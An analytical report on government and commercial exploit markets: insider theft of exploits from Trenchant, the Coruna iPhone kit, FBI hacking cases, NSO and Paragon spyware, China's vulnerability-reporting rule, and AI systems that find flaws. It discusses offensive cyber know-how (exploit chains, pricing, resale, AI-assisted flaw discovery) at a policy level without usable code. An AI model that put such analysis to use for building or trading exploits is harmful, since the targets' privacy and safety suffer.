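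Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. A judge sentenced him on 24 February 2026 to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. He had taken at least eight "cyber-exploit components" that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. The Justice Department said the contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million.

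The official figure for the company's loss, $35 million, is uncertain. Williams accepted it in his plea agreement, but it matches an estimate he had given the FBI for only two of the eight tools. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The companies' evidence is under seal and the court cancelled the hearing on it, so outsiders cannot check the loss figure or the $10 million award. Both figures also measure only harm to a business, so they don't show what happened to people whose devices the tools could open.

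The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, a Russian firm that advertises itself as a reseller of exploits to customers including the Russian government. The US Treasury, which imposed sanctions on the firm and its owner on the day of the sentencing, said that Operation Zero had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code he sold to the Russians in use by a South Korean broker, a sign that it had been resold. He still sold the Russians at least one more tool afterwards.

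There is much less evidence about victims. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro says the exploits were "likely used" against numerous people, but the announcement names none of them. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the intelligence agencies' statement of the harm is also sealed. The Treasury sanctioned a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals, for helping Operation Zero's owner. The Treasury did not say that the tools had reached criminals, but this connection makes it plausible.

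Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that his client had picked the ones he thought "least likely to create harm". Even if Williams believed this, he could not control what the buyer did with them. The Justice Department did not say in its announcements whether anyone had warned the makers of the affected software, which matters to everyone who used it.

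### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an exploit kit of the same name, which Google's researchers pieced together during 2025. The kit contains 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

In February 2025 the researchers captured parts of one exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using against carefully chosen targets. That summer they found the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors. By the end of the year a profit-seeking group operating from China had put the exploit kit on a large number of fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors, regardless of their location. In one place the group mistakenly left up a developer's version of the kit that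 still contained internal names, including Coruna.

iVerify had been tracking the kit independently, and both published their findings on 3 March 2026. An iVerify executive put the number of affected devices at 42,000 or more, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). Google's researchers could not tell how the kit had passed from one user to the next, but suspected an active second-hand market in exploits.

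They did not name a builder either. They noted that native English speakers seemed to have written the comments in the code, which fits an American contractor but would also fit a British or Australian one. iVerify went further, though its confidence varied. Its press release mentions "some evidence" that Coruna is a leaked US government framework, while its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), dated the same day, lists the kit as "Built by the United States". Rocky Cole, the company's co-founder, told Wired that the tools were "very likely" American, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). He based this partly on how well the code was written and on remarks in it that reminded him of insider jokes among American defence programmers. Cole knows that field, but this is one person's impression, and his company sells protection against such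 attacks.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has better evidence for the narrower claim that Coruna builds on code from an earlier spying campaign. In 2023 it discovered that somebody had been spying on the iPhones of dozens of its employees, and it named the campaign Operation Triangulation. After analysing Coruna's code, Kaspersky (2026) concluded that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of one from Triangulation, and that the same author wrote both. Two other exploits in the kit share Triangulation's underlying code but date from after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. This pattern looks like the work of developers who had the original source code and kept adding to it, since someone copying from the published details would be unlikely to produce it. Kaspersky's technical report, *Coruna* (2026), also traces the whole kit to the Triangulation framework, but words this broader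 conclusion a little more cautiously ("We assume").

If Kaspersky is right, the remaining question is who built the tools for Triangulation. The Russian government blamed the United States, but it has obvious reasons to do so whether or not the accusation is true. The NSA declined to comment, and Kaspersky's two reports on Coruna name no state. The link between Coruna and Triangulation is strong, but US involvement in Triangulation, though plausible, is unproven.

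It is even less certain that anyone stole the kit. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, so whoever built Coruna may have sold some of it deliberately. When the Justice Department announced Williams's plea and sentence, it did not mention Coruna or say which products his eight components attacked. The timing suggests a possible connection, because he was sentenced a week before the two reports.

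### How often do governments lose their exploits?

One of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world lost control of EternalBlue, and Williams stole exploits from a contractor whose network was cut off from the internet. An agency therefore cannot promise that it will keep control of an exploit. The likelihood of a loss is much harder to estimate, because neither the number of exploits lost nor the number held is public.

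The count of known losses is almost certainly too low, because each of these cases came to light only after somebody did something a careful thief would avoid. The Shadow Brokers advertised the exploits they held. Somebody noticed a broker offering a Trenchant component for sale, but only two and a half years after Williams first approached the Russians. The group in China attacked so many people that Google could collect a few hundred samples. If a foreign intelligence service copied an exploit, used it sparingly and told nobody, the theft might never be recorded.

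The public record also leaves out the exploits that stayed secret, because an agency that uses a tool for years and retires it without incident does not announce it. Losing 30 exploits in a decade would be a disaster for American agencies and their suppliers if they had 100, but a fairly good record if they had 10,000. Healey's estimate that the NSA held dozens of flaws is of limited help because it covers one agency at one time and excludes contractors and allies.

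Theft also follows a different pattern from rediscovery. At the RAND rate of 5.7 per cent a year, an agency with 50 secret flaws would lose about three a year to rediscovery. If nobody ever rediscovered a flaw, but there were a 5.7 per cent chance each year that an insider would steal the whole collection, the average loss would be the same. But the agency would lose nothing for many years and then lose all 50 at once, and software makers would have to fix them all in a hurry.

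The risk of a leak also rises with the number of organisations that hold an exploit, because even an agency with perfect security can lose its exclusive hold on a flaw through somebody else's employee. Trenchant's customers are spread over five countries. If five organisations held the same exploit, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it within five years would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.98^25).

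### Damage after the patch

People who defend keeping some flaws secret have a good reply, which is that most of the known damage came after a patch existed.

| Attack | Patch released | Attack seen | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days |
| Coruna, surveillance customer | 22 January 2024 | February 2025 | about 13 months |
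| Coruna, fake financial sites | 22 January 2024 | end of 2025 | almost two years |

The Coruna dates refer to the flaw the kit used to begin its attack on the newest phones it could handle. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch but hadn't. On this view, the main problem is slow updating. The hospitals would probably have been slow to install an earlier patch too, and attackers could have studied that one just as easily.

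This is a fair point about Coruna's later victims, although not everybody can update an old phone. Google advised people who couldn't update to turn on Lockdown Mode, the iPhone's high-security setting, because the kit stopped running when it detected that mode. The argument is weaker for EternalBlue. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it began using it, hospitals would have had more than five years to install the patch before WannaCry, instead of 59 days. Some would still have missed it, but organisations replace old computers over five years, and new ones usually come with the old patches installed.

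The reply also depends on somebody noticing the theft in time. Microsoft could patch Windows a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue because the NSA, according to the Post, knew of the theft. Trenchant did not know that its exploits had been stolen for two and a half years. The State Department describes what Williams sold as zero-day exploits, so people with fully updated devices had no defence against a buyer who used them.

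The damage record is also biased, because victims of spying are harder to count than WannaCry's were. Attacks that happen before a patch exists are therefore the most likely to be missing from the total. One of the flaws Coruna exploited was a zero-day until Apple patched it in January 2024, and Google's account of the kit's spread begins more than a year later.

Agencies could reduce the harm by warning the software's maker when an exploit goes missing. The VEP's emergency review starts only after the government learns of an attack, and the exemption for purchases may have kept Trenchant's products out of the process. A rule that applied as soon as a tool went missing could have started repairs in October 2024, ten months before Williams confessed. But Trenchant would first have had to work out which tools were missing, and its customers would have lost access they were still using, perhaps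 to fix a flaw whose exploit had never been stolen.

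## Police hacking and the commercial spyware market

Few police forces can build their own exploits, so most buy them. The best-known purchase let the FBI open a dead attacker's iPhone, ending a court fight in which it had insisted that it could not do so without Apple's help.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used. His employer, a local government agency, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but nobody had the passcode. The phone forced delays between guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. Without those protections, a computer could quickly have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes.

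On 16 February 2016 prosecutors obtained an order requiring Apple to help them get into an iPhone. Monteiro explains that Apple would have had to write a version of the phone's operating system without the erase function and sign it with the company's cryptographic key, so that the phone would accept it. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple replied that the act did not authorise such an order, that the burden violated its right to due process, and that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech.

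No judge ruled on those arguments. On 21 March prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way in, and a week later they said the bureau had the data. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000.

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, suspected that one of the bureau's technical units had known how to open a locked iPhone and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) found no evidence of that. The FBI could not open the phone when its director, James Comey, told Congress so, but it had not searched properly for a way to do it. The unit in charge of the phone asked colleagues and other agencies only for techniques they already had, and did not ask anyone to check with outside vendors.

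A second unit, which hacks computers remotely, worked closely with a vendor whose method for that model of iPhone was almost 90 per cent complete. The unit's chief had long understood that there was a "line in the sand" against using national security tools in criminal cases. He started calling vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. The vendor then gave the job priority and demonstrated the method on 20 March. The FBI later told the inspector general that the vendor had finished the work unprompted, which contradicted the chief's testimony.

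EFF (2018), a digital rights group, took the inspector general's findings as support for its view that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. That is a fair reading of the attitude of the head of the unit in charge of the phone, who admitted that he was frustrated when the case collapsed and had asked his colleague why he had brought in a vendor. But the inspector general did not find that the bureau's leaders shared his priorities. They had relied on untested assurances from subordinates, and on that basis the government told a court that only Apple could help.

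### Playpen

A year earlier the FBI had used an exploit on a far larger scale. Playpen was a child abuse site on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by relaying their traffic through several computers. In February 2015 the FBI took over the site and ran it for about two weeks. It sent visitors code that exploited a flaw in their browser to reveal their real internet addresses. Agents could then ask the internet provider for the customer's name and apply for a warrant to search their home.

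Gizmodo reported that the FBI obtained the addresses of about 1,300 computers in its investigation of a site with an estimated 215,000 registered members. Liberty Nation, a political opinion site, puts the figure at no fewer than 8,000 computers in more than 120 countries, under a single warrant. The lower number may cover only the United States. Defence lawyers objected that federal rules generally confined a magistrate's search warrants to the magistrate's own district. A rule change in December 2016 removed that limit for computers whose location is concealed.

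Jay Michaud, a school employee being prosecuted in Washington state, asked to see the exploit the FBI had used to identify him, and Judge Robert Bryan ordered the bureau to show it to Michaud's lawyers. The FBI refused and classified the code. Bryan then threw out the evidence, Government Technology reported. In March 2017 prosecutors asked him to dismiss the case, writing that the government "must now choose between disclosure of classified information and dismissal" (quoted in The Next Web, 2017).

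Zachary Goldman, a security law specialist at New York University, told Gizmodo that the FBI was protecting its ability to use the technique again. The bureau later counted at least 350 U.S. arrests from the operation, so giving up one prosecution to protect a method that had identified hundreds of people may have seemed worthwhile. Christopher Soghoian objected that the secrecy left the flaw open for criminals to find and use. His objection grows stronger the longer the secrecy lasts, and the FBI was still guarding the code two years after the operation ended.

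### The lawful hacking proposal

The San Bernardino case matches only half of what Bellovin and colleagues proposed in *Lawful Hacking*. The FBI got its data through an existing flaw, and Apple did not have to write software that weakened its own phone. But the FBI never told Apple about the flaw, while *Lawful Hacking* calls for police to report every flaw to the vendor immediately.

Prompt reporting might also have helped in the Playpen prosecutions. The operation lasted only two weeks, so the FBI could probably have reported the flaw at the start and finished before many users had a patch. The flaw would have been fixed by the time Michaud's lawyers asked for the code, leaving the government with less to protect, though it might still have wanted to hide other parts of the tool.

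The strongest practical objection to the plan is cost. In a hypothetical case, a police agency pays $2 million for an exploit and uses it on 100 phones over two years, at $20,000 a phone. If the agency reports the flaw on the first day and reaches only ten phones before the patch arrives, each phone costs $200,000. Sellers would either refuse to deal with police or charge them for the business lost to the patch. The plan therefore suits agencies that find flaws themselves better than agencies that buy exploits.

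The Playpen case also weakens the researchers' expectation that hacking would be hard to use on many people at once. The FBI used one flaw and control of one website to reach at least 1,300 computers. This worked because everyone it wanted to identify came to the same site, which is not true of most suspects.

Another objection is that hacking can collect far more than a wiretap. A senior manager at NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, testified in 2024 that its Pegasus spyware could collect a target's locations and calls, switch on the microphone and take pictures with the camera (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial*, 2025). A judge who authorises hacking would have to limit what the tool collects and rely on the police or the vendor to enforce the limit.

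### What a phone exploit costs

An exploit may change hands several times before an agency uses it. A researcher finds a flaw and sells it, often to a broker, who tests it and looks for a buyer. A spyware vendor chains it with other flaws, adds software that collects and sends back data, and sells the system to governments with updates and support. Some firms do several of these jobs. Mark Dowd, for example, founded Azimuth Security, which did vulnerability research for government customers and later became part of L3Harris, the parent company of Trenchant.

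Brokers advertise prices to attract researchers. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a complete Android exploit chain that would survive a restart. Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Trenchant's tools, advertised up to $20 million for top phone exploits in September 2023. In April 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. These figures are offers, not sale prices. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), Dowd said almost nothing Zerodium received would meet the conditions for its top price.

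Buyers want a silent, fast and reliable tool that works on many kinds of phone. An "Android exploit" may work only on certain brands, or freeze the phone if the attacker guesses the model wrong. Dowd said that an attacker may need to be near the target to use a flaw in a phone's radio chip, but might need only the target's Apple ID to use one in Apple's iMessage. He also said that published exploits often work only on the few phones their authors tested, and that making one reliable across many devices is often most of the work.

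His example was Stagefright, a set of Android flaws that made headlines in 2015 because they affected most Android phones. The flaws were worth much less than commentators assumed. Well-known researchers worked on them for a long time without producing a quiet, reliable attack by text message, and a buyer would also have needed another exploit to take full control of the phone.

Phone exploits cost the most because phone makers keep adding barriers. Dowd says a vendor that once had to maintain about three parts of an exploit chain may now need five, and losing one can make the rest useless. If each part has a 20 per cent chance of failing within a year, going from three parts to five cuts the chain's chance of lasting the year from about 51 per cent to 33 per cent. Years ago, Dowd predicted prices above $10 million. He also expected some customers to settle for less, such as copying one file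 without taking over the whole phone.

### NSO Group and WhatsApp

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. Its engineers had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app, which sent the attack through WhatsApp's servers. WhatsApp sued that October, and in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for violating federal and California computer crime laws and breaching WhatsApp's terms of service.

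In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. That October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, reducing the total award to $4,447,190. According to Courthouse News, she did so because she lacked a sufficient basis for calling NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction, which threatens NSO's business far more than the damages do. It bars NSO from developing or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp and from creating accounts there, and requires it to destroy code that depends on the service. NSO told the court that the injunction could force it out of business. It also argued that its continued collection of WhatsApp messages was legal because it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus. Hamilton answered that WhatsApp sells privacy,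 and that reading its users' messages without permission damages that product.

NSO says the injunction does not apply to its government customers and that they will keep using its technology (Geo News, 2025). Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in December 2025 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). NSO has appealed the liability findings, the damages and the injunction, and was still filing briefs in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

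The injunction has already proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had created 23 new accounts and sent malicious links. The evidence came from one investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, who said the accounts had technical signs that Meta had previously linked to NSO, without disclosing the details. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that this was not "clear and convincing evidence". Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, stresses that Hamilton did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

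WhatsApp lost for much the same reason the FBI lost its case against Michaud. Each refused to show the other side how it had identified the culprit. WhatsApp feared that spyware companies would use the information to avoid detection. Smalley (2026) notes in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry. Courts can keep evidence from the public, but the accused company's lawyers normally need to see enough of it to respond. Unless WhatsApp finds evidence it is willing to share, NSO could break the injunction without much risk of punishment.

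### Paragon and the US government

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, sells Graphite, spyware that can read encrypted messages on a phone without the target clicking a link. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's US subsidiary in September 2024. Within weeks, the Biden administration stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order. The order bars agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk or that foreign governments may misuse. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025.

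According to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), a federal procurement notice shows that the contract closed on 20 January 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security says ICE has no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. The department would not say whether ICE can still use Paragon's tools through a third party. In an April letter, ICE's acting director acknowledged approving a commercial spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, but did not name it.

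In a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), Senator Gary Peters asked ICE how many people it had targeted with Graphite, how many were Americans, and under what legal authority it had targeted them. His staff had been asking for a briefing since December without getting a substantive answer.

Buyers have already misused Paragon's Graphite spyware, or at least used it on people who were not obvious criminals. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that attackers had targeted about 90 of its users with the tool, including journalists and activists. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy's intelligence services after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether they had used Graphite on a journalist. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) cites a Wired report that Paragon has no technical way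 to detect misuse or switch off an abusive customer. The company says its system stops working after about 12 hours without updates, so it can cut off a customer, but it must first learn of the abuse from someone else.

Paragon's American owner plans to list it on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026 as part of REDLattice. The two businesses had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June, up 29 per cent, according to Smalley's *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (2026). A listed company has to disclose more about its finances and risks, but those disclosures will not necessarily reveal which police forces use Paragon's spyware or on whom.

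### How often do police hack?

Germany publishes some of the numbers that Peters could not get. Its Federal Office of Justice counts orders that let police hack a device, either to intercept messages before the device encrypts them or to search its stored data. In 2023 courts issued about 130 such orders, and police carried out a little over half. German courts approve well over 10,000 ordinary telephone and internet intercepts a year, so hacking accounts for roughly one order in a hundred.

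Even official counts can mislead. For 2019, the first year with full figures, the office reported that police had carried out 368 interceptions by hacking, then corrected the number to three after finding that local authorities had filled in the forms wrongly. The number of orders is also a poor measure of how many people police hack. The FBI needed only one warrant for Playpen, so it would count as one order, compared with the 1,735 wiretaps that American judges authorised in 2025. The American courts publish no comparable count of hacking.

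### Will AI make spyware easier to build?

Spyware has been expensive partly because few people can find and exploit flaws in a modern phone. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* (May 2026) argues that AI is removing that limit. It predicts that existing vendors will produce more exploits, new firms will enter the market with less money, and less skilled customers will operate the tools. Sanctions would hurt less, because a vendor with lower costs can survive on fewer sales. Some governments might stop buying spyware and develop their own.

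The argument is plausible, but its evidence is indirect, and the analysts do not name any vendor that has used AI to build an exploit. They cite Google's report that hackers had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day. That case shows the method works, but it did not involve a spyware vendor. They also cite Google's finding that vendors and their customers led the count of zero-days in 2025, which shows only that vendors have a strong reason to want AI's help. Their other example, the spread of the iPhone exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword to criminals, fits the argument less well, and Coruna's spread is better evidence that exploits get resold.

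Dowd's account of the trade suggests another reason for caution. If most of the work is making an exploit reliable on many phones, a vendor that finds more flaws still has most of the work to do. But he was speaking in 2024, and AI can now do a good deal of that engineering too.

Phone makers can use the same AI models as attackers to check their own code, and fixing one flaw is enough to stop an attack that relies on a long chain of them. Some analysts also want makers to rewrite sensitive code in programming languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes. Some researchers expect usable flaws to run out. If AI is instead making spyware cheaper to build, brokers should start offering less for complete chains of phone exploits. Their offers in 2023 and 2024 were still well above those of 2019, but AI could not yet do much of the work of building exploits.

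## China's rule that flaws be reported to the state

Since September 2021, companies that sell software or hardware in China have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. The Chinese government also finds and buys flaws, which is how spyware vendors and Western agencies have to get theirs. American officials and researchers believe that China's spies use the company reports. Chinese documents show how the reports could reach the spies, but not what the spies do with them.

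### What the rule requires

Three government bodies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the Cyberspace Administration (which regulates the internet). *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) covers the duties one by one.

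Product makers have the heaviest duties. A maker that learns of a flaw must check it at once, fix it promptly, tell users how to protect themselves, and report it to the industry ministry's online platform within two days. A maker that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000).

Companies that only run networks must fix flaws in those networks, but it is less clear whether they must report the flaws. Duan and Xie list no reporting duty for these companies, while Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies the two-day limit to network operators too. The authorities may also expect more than the rule's text requires. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that Alibaba did not make.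 In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take this as a sign that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code.

The rule encourages individual researchers to report flaws but does not require them to. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless the maker agrees and the two ministries assess the case first. They may not publish attack tools or exaggerate a flaw's danger, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw. They also may not disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign person or organisation except the product's maker.

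That exception matters a great deal to foreign companies. According to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, Chinese researchers contributed 27 per cent of the flaws reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. They can still send such reports, but if the maker does business in China, each report starts its two-day deadline for telling the state about the flaw.

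English accounts sometimes make the rule sound stricter than it is. It bans collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws only when this is done illegally, a limit that The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* leaves out. The duty to report flaws within two days falls mainly on the product's owner, who already knows about them. Microsoft, however, called the rule the first in the world to make people report flaws to a government before the owner hears of them, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

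### The government's stated purpose

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2021) published an explanation eight days after the rule. The ministry said the main purpose was to protect national cybersecurity and keep important networks running safely. It justified the deadline by arguing that news of a flaw can spread quickly through websites, the media and conferences and harm large numbers of users. It also complained that some platforms had published the flaws they collected without permission.

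These are good reasons to make companies fix flaws quickly, but weaker reasons to give the ministry the details before a patch exists, because the maker has to write the patch. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge a possible defensive use. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can update their products to detect an attack before the patch is ready. The researchers could not confirm that the companies have this access.

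The ministry does not mention the intelligence services in its explanation, so it neither confirms nor denies that they see the reports. It promises to share information with other flaw databases but does not name them. Beijing regularly rejects American accusations of hacking and makes its own in return, but its general denials do not establish who reads the reports.

### One report's path

Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds a flaw that lets her take control of an office router whose American maker also sells in China. If she tells the maker on Monday, it must report the flaw to China's industry ministry by Wednesday. The rule forbids her from warning a friend in Singapore who uses the same router.

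The ministry must then share it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that responds to computer attacks. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares the data with selected partners so that they can protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with ties to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. If the maker needs 60 days to write a patch, the state knows about the flaw for up to 58 days before any user can fix it.

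The regulation requires the ministry to share reports, and CNCERT/CC's charter and partner lists show who gets its data. The documents do not show how soon the ministry passes a report on, how much detail it includes, or whether the partners see every unpatched flaw. Cary and Del Rosso could not inspect the ministry's platform, because it admits only Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. They infer from motive that hackers use the flaws, arguing that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored such material. That inference is reasonable, but they do not trace any single flaw from a company's filing to an attack.

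*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, states as fact that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) exploits flaws submitted to the government. The best public evidence for this predates the rule and comes from a separate, MSS-run database, the CNNVD. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the database was holding back serious flaws while state hackers used them. The monthly reports on the database's website stop in the month that Recorded Future published its analysis.

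The MSS can therefore get flaws directly. The 2021 rule encourages people to report flaws to four databases, one of which belongs to the MSS. The MSS also had 151 partner companies by 2023, up from 15 in 2016, and each must supply flaws to keep its status. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership quotas that the partners must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, but outsiders cannot check how many they actually send.

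CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in the equipment that controls factories and power plants, but in 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry is not passing researchers' reports on to the makers, since a maker that knew of a flaw would normally patch it, and CNCERT/CC could then publish it. One foreign company told them that it was filing its own flaws with the ministry and getting none back, while reports from China had dropped sharply. If this is common, some flaws stay unpatched much longer than in the router example. But researchers may also have stopped reporting. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) found that reports from some Chinese companies had already fallen after the US government put those companies on a trade blacklist.

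### Did the rule lead to more zero-day attacks?

Microsoft (2022) reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and said the increase "likely reflects" the first full year of the reporting rule. The timing is poor evidence for this. The rule took effect in September 2021 and Microsoft's data ran from July 2021 to June 2022, so the data covered only the rule's first ten months. Risky Biz News listed the five zero-days that Microsoft offered as possible examples and noted that no solid evidence for the link had yet turned up. Attackers were exploiting one of the five, in SolarWinds' file-transfer software, in July 2021, before the rule took effect.

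Worldwide counts don't support Microsoft's claim either. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, counted 81 exploited zero-days in 2021, a record, and 55 in 2022. The rule took effect only after two-thirds of 2021 had passed. The counts cover attackers from every country, so Chinese use may have risen while the total fell, but they show how much the total can change from one year to the next for other reasons.

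China had also been keeping more flaws within the country since 2017, when it stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests. One company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would prioritise sending flaws to the MSS database instead. Recorded Future (2023) noticed that different Chinese state groups were sharing exploits, and thought common suppliers and national policy on flaws had both probably contributed. Any of these could increase the use of zero-days even if foreign companies reported no flaws.

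Filing dates would allow a better test, and makers that comply with the rule have them. The case against the rule would be strong if Chinese groups often exploited the reported flaws between the filing and the patch, but much less often exploited similar flaws from makers that don't file. Until companies release those dates, Microsoft's explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Chinese AI that finds flaws

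China began trying to automate this work well before today's AI models. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests in which teams build software to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. The most prominent company in the field is now 360, one of China's largest security firms. Its chief executive said in 2017 that flaws were "important strategic resources" that should stay in China.

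In 2026, 360 won the Tianfu Cup, a revived Chinese hacking contest, and credited AI with contributing to about half of the flaws it identified there. It claimed that its AI system had found close to 1,000 flaws in all, more than 50 of them of high severity. One was a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had supposedly gone unnoticed for about eight years. 360's claim to have discovered a Windows flaw is doubtful, because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, as SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* points out. 360 and those researchers may also have found it independently, which would make it a case of rediscovery.

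By June the company's total had reached 3,432. The founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented the system as China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos and called such AI a national strategic asset for defence and attack, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, but said 360 made up for this by combining them with its experts' knowledge, databases of flaws and automated tools. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who studied the company's earlier claims, thought its system was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up parts of the search, than to Mythos.

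Chinese authorities had confirmed only 105 of the 3,432 flaws, about 3 per cent. The rest could be genuine flaws waiting for review, duplicates or false alarms. 360's smaller project on Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, gives a better idea of quality. The company reported 13 zero-days, and the developers confirmed 12 and had fixed five, according to company publicity carried by Caijing (2026). Other companies are doing similar work, including Tencent, whose *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the results of its own team of AI agents.

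State bodies have taken an interest in these systems. In September 2026 the MSS database named 360 among its first outstanding partners for finding and reporting flaws in AI systems, according to Sina Finance (2026). A month later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helps oversee the industry ministry's reporting platform, published the first results of its tests of AI agents that find flaws. 360's system passed, People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026) reported. A top-tier MSS partner with such a system could probably meet its annual quota of 35 flaws within days, though none of this proves that spies receive the AI's findings.

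### When machines produce the reports

The number of unpatched flaws in the ministry's files depends on how many reports arrive and how long makers take to fix the flaws. If companies file *n* reports a day, each two days after discovery, and the average patch takes *d* days, the ministry has about *n* × (*d* − 2) unpatched flaws at any time. The figures below are invented, except for the nine days, which Cary and Del Rosso cite as Mandiant's average for 2018 and 2019.

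| Reports a day | Days to patch | Unpatched flaws on file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 70 |
| 10 | 60 | 580 |
| 100 | 9 | 700 |
| 100 | 60 | 5,800 |

If AI multiplies the reports by ten and makers patch no faster, the state has ten times as many unpatched flaws to choose from. That number falls if AI also helps makers write patches. If a maker could patch every flaw within two days, its reports to the ministry would be useful to an attacker only against devices whose owners had not updated.

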